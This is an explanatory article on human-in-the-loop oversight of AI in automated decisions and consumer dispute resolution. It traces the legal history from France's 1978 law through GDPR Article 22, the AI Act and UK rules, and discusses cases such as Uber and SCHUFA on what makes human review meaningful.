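# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI in automated decisions and dispute resolution

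## Automated decisions, disputes and the human in the loop

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person takes part in a decision that an AI system prepares or makes, or can overrule it. Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to grant credit, set pay and assess benefit claims, and European data protection law gives people some protection against decisions in which no person has really taken part. Mediators, arbitrators, tribunals and complaint bodies now use similar tools in disputes between two parties, and lawmakers and arbitration institutions have to decide how far the same safeguard should apply there.

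*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, people supply labels and corrections that developers use to train a model further. A complaint body that promises its users "a human in the loop" could mean any of these. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase for this reason in *Humanwashing*, arguing that it implies safety while hiding what the person does and what their presence achieves. They compare its use to greenwashing.

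### In, on and over the loop

Suppose a consumer buys a laptop online for €600. After five months it stops charging, and the consumer asks for a refund. The trader refuses, saying that liquid has damaged the charging port. The evidence consists of an invoice, a few photographs, a repair shop's report and a dozen messages. The trader uses an AI system to handle refund requests, and its staff could have any of several roles in that process.

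Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a test: would the process still produce a decision if the person did nothing? If the system drafts a refusal but cannot send it until an employee clicks "approve", the employee is in the loop. Baum and Laux call this position a gate, and it remains one however routine the click becomes. If the system sends refusals by itself while an employee watches the queue and can stop or change one, the employee is on the loop and holds a switch. When the employee is away, no refusals go out in the first arrangement, but all of them do in the second. Baum and Laux think the two arrangements differ in kind, although an older scale of automation levels places them one step apart, as though the machine merely had slightly more authority in one than in the other.

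A person can also be over the loop, setting the system's aims and checking its aggregate results. Here, that person would be a manager who writes the refund policy and reads the monthly figures on refusals and complaints, but may never hear about this laptop. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the trade-offs of each position. Approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is faster but depends on attention, which fades. Aggregate review works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

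Human oversight helps a claimant most when the overseer can act before the decision takes effect. If a system refuses a consumer's refund claim in February and a manager corrects the refund policy in March, the correction doesn't help that consumer unless somebody reopens the file.

The terms for human oversight are not settled. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines list "human-in-command" beside the in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, explain it as ultimate human authority over the system, but their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. If nothing happens without the researcher's approval, the researcher is in the loop. A person can also be in the loop at one step of a process but not at another. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver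 who must confirm each lane change but can only override the car's choice of route. A clerk at a complaint body might likewise have to confirm that a claim is admissible, while software sorts the evidence unsupervised.

### Decision support and solely automated decisions

Lawyers usually start from a different distinction, between solely automated decisions and decision support, in which the AI output informs a person who then decides. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United Kingdom, the statutory section headed *Automated decision-making* replaces that article and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human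 involvement" in taking it. Roughly, involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, though regulators have developed more detailed tests.

Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples of both decision support and solely automated decisions. The guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, covers automated decision-making (ADM) and was updated in March 2026. In its example of decision support, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. In another example, a bank's system profiles customers and decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats this as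 lacking meaningful human involvement. Having a person review an outcome only when an affected party asks therefore leaves the original decision solely automated.

Some automatic results merely apply a rule that a human has already made. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will accept. On the same reasoning, a web form that rejects every refund request made after a fixed deadline applies the trader's rule. But a system that uses the photographs, the repair report and the customer's past returns to conclude that liquid caused the fault makes a decision about a person. It is less certain whether the refusal of €600 is also "significant" in the legal sense. The ICO considers the effect on the person's finances, among other things, and the same sum can matter much more to one customer than to another.

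A decision-support tool can also become automated decision-making in practice without any change to the software. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Durham Constabulary, an English police force, adopted a tool in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. The EDPS links this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the process is automated.

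Darapaneni and colleagues divide the process more finely, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the laptop case, "liquid damage is likely" is a prediction and "refuse the refund" is a recommendation. The decision is made when a person or system adopts the recommendation, and execution means notifying the consumer and closing the file. A human who is involved only at execution has little influence over the outcome.

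### Procedures for settling the dispute

When a consumer contests a trader's refusal, alternative dispute resolution (ADR) covers the ways of settling the dispute outside the courts. The European Union's main law on consumer ADR, *Directive 2013/11/EU* (2013), applies to complaints by consumers against traders. It distinguishes procedures by whether the third party brings the parties together, proposes a solution or imposes one, and a procedure can combine these. The directive excludes direct negotiation and the trader's own complaint department, although many disputes end there. According to a European Parliament summary, each member state decides whether its ADR bodies may impose a solution.

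The laptop claim fits this framework well. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends the earlier law, expressly mentions disputes over the legal guarantee, the consumer's statutory rights when goods are defective. According to its recitals, ADR should preferably be free for the consumer, or cost at most a nominal fee. The trader can often decline to take part, unless national or EU law makes participation compulsory in its sector.

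The usual dispute resolution procedures range from those in which the parties keep all the power to those in which a third party has it. The details vary by country and scheme.

| Procedure | Who decides | Does the result bind? | How can a party challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | The consumer and the trader | Yes, as a contract, once both agree | On ordinary contract grounds, such as fraud or duress |
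| Mediation | The parties, with help from a neutral mediator | Only if the parties reach a settlement | On the same contract grounds |
| Conciliation | The parties, often after a neutral conciliator proposes terms | Only if both accept the terms | On the same contract grounds |
| Ombudsman recommendation | An ombudsman assesses the complaint, and the parties choose whether to follow the recommendation | Usually not, though some schemes bind the trader once the consumer accepts | By rejecting it and going to court; where a decision binds, often only by a review of its legality |
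| Arbitration | An arbitrator whom the parties choose, or whom an institution appoints for them | Yes, because the parties agreed to arbitrate | By asking a court to set the award aside, usually on narrow grounds such as an unfair procedure |
| Tribunal or court | A tribunal member or judge | Yes, whether or not the defendant agreed to the procedure | By appeal, often within strict limits |

Mediation and conciliation overlap, and some legal systems use the words interchangeably. Where they differ, the conciliator is freer to suggest an answer. An ombudsman is an independent official or body that investigates complaints. Ombudsman schemes, arbitration and many tribunals are quasi-judicial processes, in which a body outside the ordinary courts finds facts and applies rules to them. An arbitrator who has to rule on the refund probably must find out whether liquid entered the charging port,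 but a mediator does not need to.

### What an AI system could do in each procedure

Software for resolving disputes predates current AI. *Putting the Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Abbott and Elliott, 2023) describes a system that RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1970s and 1980s to support settlements in Californian product liability cases. It needed several thousand if-then rules even for this narrow class of disputes. Abbott and Elliott place current tools on a spectrum from assistive, where the software informs a human neutral, to automated, where it can replace one. They also cite earlier writers' suggestion that AI has become a "fourth party" to the procedure, alongside the two disputants and the neutral.

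In direct negotiation over the laptop, an AI assistant could classify the claim as a guarantee dispute, show the consumer how similar claims tend to end and draft an offer. The trader could use one too. Either side can still say no, so bad advice causes harm by leading someone to accept too little or reject an offer they should take.

In mediation, the software could summarize the messages and suggest questions about what each side needs. The answers might show that the consumer wants a working computer by Monday more than the cash, and that the trader would gladly send a replacement. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 over the termination of a lease and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept its answer, $275,000, secret. Both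 sides agreed to accept the unseen number if they remained stuck, then went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. The Harvard article attributes the settlement to their wish not to leave the matter to a chatbot. This is a single case, and the parties might have settled anyway.

A conciliator could go further and let the software propose terms, such as letting the consumer keep the laptop and receive €400. Abbott and Elliott describe one such commercial tool, Smartsettle, which works out a compromise and gives it to a human neutral, who can pass it on or substitute another proposal. At an ombudsman's office, the system could check whether the complaint is admissible, compare the repair report with the photographs and draft the recommendation. In arbitration, it could draft the whole award, with reasons, for the arbitrator to sign.

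For tribunals, Abbott and Elliott point to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, where software handles intake, case management and communications and gives the parties a place to negotiate. If they cannot agree, a human tribunal member takes over and may have to impose a result.

The same model output therefore has very different effects in different procedures. A negotiator can ignore the advice "Liquid damage is likely, so no refund is due", but if that sentence appears in a draft award, the consumer will lose €600 unless the arbitrator notices a mistake. Abbott and Elliott find broad support for assistive tools, largely because the neutral keeps control of the outcome, and much more doubt about automated ones. Some commentators would accept automation for high-volume, low-value disputes, or where the parties have little room to disagree about the facts. The laptop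 claim is low in value, but its outcome depends on a disputed fact.

### What a human-in-the-loop rule would add

In an automated decision, an institution decides something about one person. When a trader's system refuses a refund by itself, a rule requiring human involvement adds a person to a process that had none. If that person reverses the refusal, the trader bears the cost, and it was the trader who chose the system and gains from its speed.

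A dispute has two opposing parties, so a reviewer who awards the consumer €600 takes it from the trader, who has an equal claim to a fair procedure and a final decision. If the loser can always ask a human to review the decision, the winner has to wait and may have to argue the case again.

Disputes usually involve humans already. On Baum and Laux's test, the consumer and the trader are themselves gates in negotiation, mediation and conciliation, since nothing binds them until both agree. An arbitrator or judge is a gate by virtue of office. A rule that only required a human somewhere in the process would therefore be met before any AI was introduced. To change anything, the rule would have to govern how the arbitrator uses a draft award, stop a platform from doing without the arbitrator, or give the losing party a right to a review. Each of those takes human time, in a procedure that people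 choose for a €600 claim because it is quick and cheap. It is an open question what such a rule would add to what the parties and their human third party already provide.

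## How human review became a legal requirement for automated decisions

A 1978 engineering report on undersea vehicles treated the human in an automated process as an operator who keeps as much control as the task needs. A French law on computer files from the same year limited how far institutions could judge people by a computer profile. Today's European rules on automated decisions descend from the French law, but much of their vocabulary comes from engineering and from a later debate about weapons.

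### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) for the US Navy's research office. Their problem was how a person on a ship could control a vehicle on the seabed. Sound takes about two seconds to travel through three kilometres of seawater, so acoustic commands arrive late and the operator sees the results later still. It helps to leave some of the work to a computer on the vehicle. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten ways of dividing it, which run roughly as follows:

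1. The human does the whole job and the computer only carries out the result.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it.
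7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the human should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

Baum and Laux think the neighbouring levels 5 and 6 differ in kind. Sheridan and Verplank treated the choice between them as a matter of design, with no level wrong in itself. A vehicle might navigate at level 7 but collect samples at level 5. The only human on the scale is the operator. In a trader's refund system, the scale would include the employee who approves refusals but not the consumer who wants €600 back.

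The operator's place on the scale is also a poor guide to what the operator can do in practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts, such as noticing a rare failure and taking over in the middle of it, while giving them less practice. Meg Leta Jones, a technology law scholar at Georgetown University, applied this to legislation in an early article. She argues that laws centred on the automation neglect how people and machines depend on each other, and that humans will always be in the loop somewhere. If so, requiring a human does very little unless the law also covers that person's task, tools and workload.

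### Responsibility for autonomous weapons

The debate on autonomous weapons brought these phrases to a wider public. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without human input. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It included on-the-loop weapons in that category if human supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop.

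One of the main arguments, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow had set out in 2007, was about blame. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, its programmers may have had no way to foresee the act, its commander may have had no way to control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that deploying the weapon is unethical if nobody can fairly bear responsibility. Having a person authorise each strike seems to solve this problem.

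A human reviewer may have only ten seconds and a single screen to check a decision, and may then take the blame for an error that nobody in that position could have caught. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a human, assuming the pair will have the strengths of both and the weaknesses of neither.

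Governments have found it easier to agree that humans remain responsible than to require a human in the loop. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve every strike. In 2019 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Similarly, an arbitrator's signature on an award that software has drafted identifies who is responsible for the result, but is poor evidence that the arbitrator checked it.

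### The French law of 1978

Data protection law began to cover automated decisions because of concern about government files. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French plan, known as SAFARI, to link official records through a single identification number. The outcry led to a commission of inquiry and then to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms.

Article 2 of that law barred courts from using automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality as the basis (*pour fondement*) for any decision that involved an assessment of human conduct. Administrative and private decisions of this type could not have such processing as their sole basis (*pour seul fondement*), so a bank or a ministry could use a computer profile as long as something else also supported the decision.

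Under this law, the trader in the laptop case could have considered a program's conclusion that the customer habitually returned damaged goods, provided that the repair report also supported it, but a judge could not have relied on that conclusion. Neither restriction would have covered a program that only analysed photographs of the charging port, because such a program does not assess anyone's conduct or personality.

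Kayser-Bril's *France* (2019) describes the 1978 law as banning automated decision-making "unconditionally". The ban was unconditional in that neither consent nor a contract could lift it, but it was narrower than this description suggests. Article 3 also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Compliance was patchy, at least in the police. Kayser-Bril cites a 2011 parliamentary review which found that over a quarter of police databases had no legal authorisation.

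Applying human review to disputes is partly a return to the idea's origins, because the earliest such rule, Article 2 of the French law, was strictest about courts. But Article 2 did not mention arbitrators or mediators, and it limited what a judge could rely on rather than giving the losing party a review by another human. The amended French law keeps the stricter rule for courts, but European legislation took a different approach.

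### From the 1995 directive to the GDPR

The European Commission's 1990 proposal for a data protection directive closely followed the French wording on administrative and private decisions but left out the sentence on courts. The Commission argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they cannot do so if an institution decides using only their "data shadow". When it amended the proposal in 1992, it also warned of what is now called automation bias. It said a human decision-maker may give a computer's output too much weight because the output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

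An institution can address the first reason by letting people make their case before it decides, but the second requires a decision-maker who is able and willing to reject the machine's output.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to him", such as work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. An organisation could still automate such a decision in connection with a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". A national law could also authorise such decisions if it included safeguards.

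Article 15 did not mention human review, and it dealt with the Commission's first worry better than its second. Read literally, it no longer applied once an official adopted the computer's answer, however uncritically. It was also unclear whether a "right not to be subject" to a decision banned the decision or only let people object to it. The United Kingdom chose the weaker reading. Under its Data Protection Act 1998, a person had to write to an organisation to stop it from deciding by automated means alone, so the right was of little use to anyone who did not know the system existed.

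The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 keeps the right, and the EU's Court of Justice has since confirmed that it is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Unlike the directive, the article does not require the processing to evaluate personal aspects. The exceptions cover decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, face tighter limits.

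When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must offer at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", along with a chance to express a view and contest the decision. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The explicit right to human intervention was new in EU law.

Article 22 generally requires human involvement before a significant decision takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the system may decide first, but the person is entitled to human review on request. Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law sets the safeguards, and Article 22 does not itself guarantee human review.

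Suppose that the trader's refusal of €600 is significant enough for Article 22 and that the contract exception applies. The consumer can then demand that a person look at the file, but the article does not require a neutral reviewer, so that person can be the trader's own employee. This is a serious limitation in a dispute, because the consumer's complaint is against the trader. To get an independent review, the consumer has to turn to an ombudsman, an arbitrator or a court.

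### Different views of persons and machines

European and American lawmakers responded differently to automated data processing, according to *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017). European lawmakers saw it as a threat to human dignity and created a right to a human in the loop. On Jones's account, American lawmakers instead encouraged full automation because they regarded computers as fair and objective.

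The French law of 1978, for example, prohibited credit scores, according to Kayser-Bril. The American rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 instead favour statistical scoring. A lender may use age as a predictive factor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as age does not count against elderly applicants, while a loan officer who relies on personal judgement may use age only in narrower ways. The American rules were aimed largely at human prejudice, while the French law was meant to stop machines from reducing people to profiles.

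Both dangers can arise in the same dispute. The consumer may feel insulted that software has judged their honesty, and the trader may fear that a human adjudicator will sympathise with consumers whatever the evidence.

The contrast has also become less sharp. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) found that American law was moving toward the European approach, especially in criminal justice, although no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a computerised risk score in sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. That resembles the 1978 French rule for banks and ministries but is more permissive than the French rule for judges.

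### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI systems, whereas the GDPR regulates what an organisation does with personal data. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list covers systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, which includes alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover an ordinary shop's refund system.

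Article 14 requires that natural persons can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Take a bank whose software scores loan applications. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the score correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
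- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

If the software has mistaken parental leave for unemployment, for example, the overseer should be able to discover this and approve the loan anyway.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify others for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the loan example, the software company supplies an understandable display and a way to override the score. The bank assigns an employee who knows how to use them and has permission to do so, though the override achieves little if the bank punishes employees for using it.

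Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes it as a standard of capability, under which a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a system could comply at level 5 or 6, and perhaps at level 7 if someone can still reverse the result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for some policing and border uses.

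Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks such a standard is hard to enforce. A regulator can check records showing that the bank appointed and trained someone, but these are weak evidence that the person would catch an error. The rejected applicant cannot demand human review under Article 14, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The applicant must still rely on the GDPR for that right.

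The duties for Annex III systems are also not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 22 GDPR applies to decisions about individuals in the meantime, so Bauer goes too far in arguing that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human behind a system is a real safeguard.

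### The proposal to loosen Article 22

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR among other laws and is still going through the legislative process. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed the same month, which became the regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new wording would instead provide that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" when any of the three existing grounds applies, and only then. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The Commission did not propose to delete the paragraph on human intervention.

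EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. The prohibition and the permission logically allow the same decisions, but the framing matters because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

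The change to the contract ground would probably have more effect. At present, a consumer can argue that an automated refusal isn't "necessary" for the contract because the trader's staff could have examined the claim. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording. Under the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The organisation would therefore compare automated systems only with each other, not with a decision by staff.

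The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the change to Article 22 from its first compromise text in February 2026, a decision that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April the Council brought the amendment back in a different form. Several governments had asked for it, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). The new version restored the framing that EDRi had defended, keeping the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions, but the looser reading of "necessary" stayed in the recital. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary", so much of the practical change remained.

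A third text from the Council of the EU (2026), dated 21 May, again opened with the right and spelled out human intervention. It also dealt with requests for access to personal data, which people may need to contest an automated decision. Organisations could refuse a request made with abusive intent, such as one meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A trader could argue that this covers a consumer who wants the trader's file to sue over the laptop, though it does not obviously do so.

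On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position. The privacy organisation noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the Digital Omnibus as a proposal, and reported a European Trade Union Institute study that considers it a threat to the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply as the EU adopted it in 2016.

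## When a person's involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a person to the process can argue that the article no longer applies. If any human involvement were enough, a trader could avoid the prohibition by paying someone to approve every automated refusal. Regulators and courts have therefore looked at what the person actually does.

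European data protection authorities set out when a person's involvement counts as meaningful in guidelines that they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the requirements: the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Later guidance and rulings have added detail.

### What a reviewer needs

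Suppose an ombudsman's office uses an AI system to draft recommendations in disputes like the one over the €600 laptop, and a caseworker reviews each draft. For that review to be meaningful, the caseworker needs:

- authority to reject the draft, without a penalty for using it;
- enough competence to recognise a bad draft;
- access to the evidence, such as the photographs and the repair report;
- time to examine that evidence;
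- a chance to act before the office sends the recommendation.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 covers most of this. It calls for reviewers who understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that it puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than earlier guidance did. In the laptop dispute, the caseworker would need to know what liquid damage looks like as well as understand the software.

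The ICO's criteria do not mention time, but they require a reviewer to take the relevant data into account, and the reviewer needs time to read it. The criteria apply to each decision separately. If the office checks one draft in twenty, the other nineteen cases have no meaningful human involvement, however thorough the check is. Typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does designing the system, because designers finish their work long before anyone decides a particular claimant's case. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part, and a court case against Uber shows why such a record matters.

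### Token review at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers contested Uber's decision to close their accounts for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told all four the decision was final but gave only one any details of the alleged fraud.

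Uber replied that humans had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an "operational risk team" then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. Uber had already cited this team in the lower court (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and that court had agreed with the company on this point.

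The Court of Appeal overturned that finding, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków team was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Three of the four drivers therefore won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really taken part.

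Uber's protocols described something close to meaningful review, but the court wanted evidence that staff had carried it out. An interview is good evidence of this because the driver can supply facts that the software lacks. It isn't proof, since the interviewer might have no power to keep the account open. A caseworker can also review a file carefully without speaking to anyone.

The rulings also made the line between real and token review matter for the right under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Amsterdam court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš points out that Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. He prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision.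 On the Amsterdam reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain its software under this provision. The affected person then depends heavily on that reviewer to notice the software's mistakes.

For solely automated decisions, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and roughly how much weight each had. Trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Besides dismissals, the decisions that met the test included assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber was slow to comply in the account closure case. In October 2023, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

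A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over account suspensions and closures between 2018 and 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers had led to the investigation. This time the authority found no reviewers. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026).

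The fine is also relevant to when human review must happen. It covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, because suspended drivers could not earn money through Uber. An employee who cleared a driver a week later could not make the original suspension a human decision. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed such decisions first. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed and that the courts have not given a final ruling.

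### When a score is already the decision

Uber ran both the software and the team that supposedly reviewed its findings, but often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders and other businesses.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the claimant, known as OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

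The CJEU held that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

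The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The judgment depends heavily on how lenders behave. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the CJEU concluded that it could by relying on the German court's account of lenders' practice. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself show strong reliance, because careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate score most of the time.

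A similar arrangement could arise in dispute resolution if an outside company estimated the probability that a consumer damaged a laptop, and an ombudsman's staff rejected nearly every claim where the estimate exceeded 80 per cent. By analogy with SCHUFA, the estimate might count as the decision even though a caseworker signs each recommendation. The analogy is weaker if either party can ignore the recommendation, which may then not affect the consumer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

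### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the United Kingdom's statutory rules on automated decisions to the UK GDPR as Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement, which requires considering how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The ICO explains that human reviewers often find profiling hard to explain or challenge. For instance, a caseworker can look at a photograph of a charging port but can hardly check a finding that the consumer resembles people who damage their laptops.

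Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, where token review can conceal an unlawful decision. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise an organisation may automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Slaughter and May stress that a general privacy notice is not enough under the draft guidance, because the organisation must tell people which aspects of their own case influenced the result. The decision itself will often be lawful in Britain, but an organisation that passes off token review as real involvement deprives people of these safeguards.

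Article 22C provides for "human intervention" but does not use the word "meaningful". The Act does use it in its rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, which can sometimes omit the safeguards if they later reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. This difference seems to give a trader only a weak argument that a quick look is enough when a consumer asks for human intervention, because the consumer must also be able to contest the decision, and that would be pointless if the reviewer could not change it.

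For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much lower standard. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, a decision would avoid that label even if nobody used the opportunity. An employee on the loop would always pass this test but would fail the ICO's criteria whenever a decision went through unexamined. This standard resembles Article 14 of the AI Act, which also concerns what an overseer is able to do.

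Under Article 22D, ministers may also make regulations declaring that human involvement in certain kinds of cases is or is not meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power to decide whether ten-second approvals count as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's criteria could also change. Its consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and it planned to publish the final guidance with a revised impact assessment. Slaughter and May expected a statutory code of practice during 2026. Organisations should check the final text before relying on these criteria.

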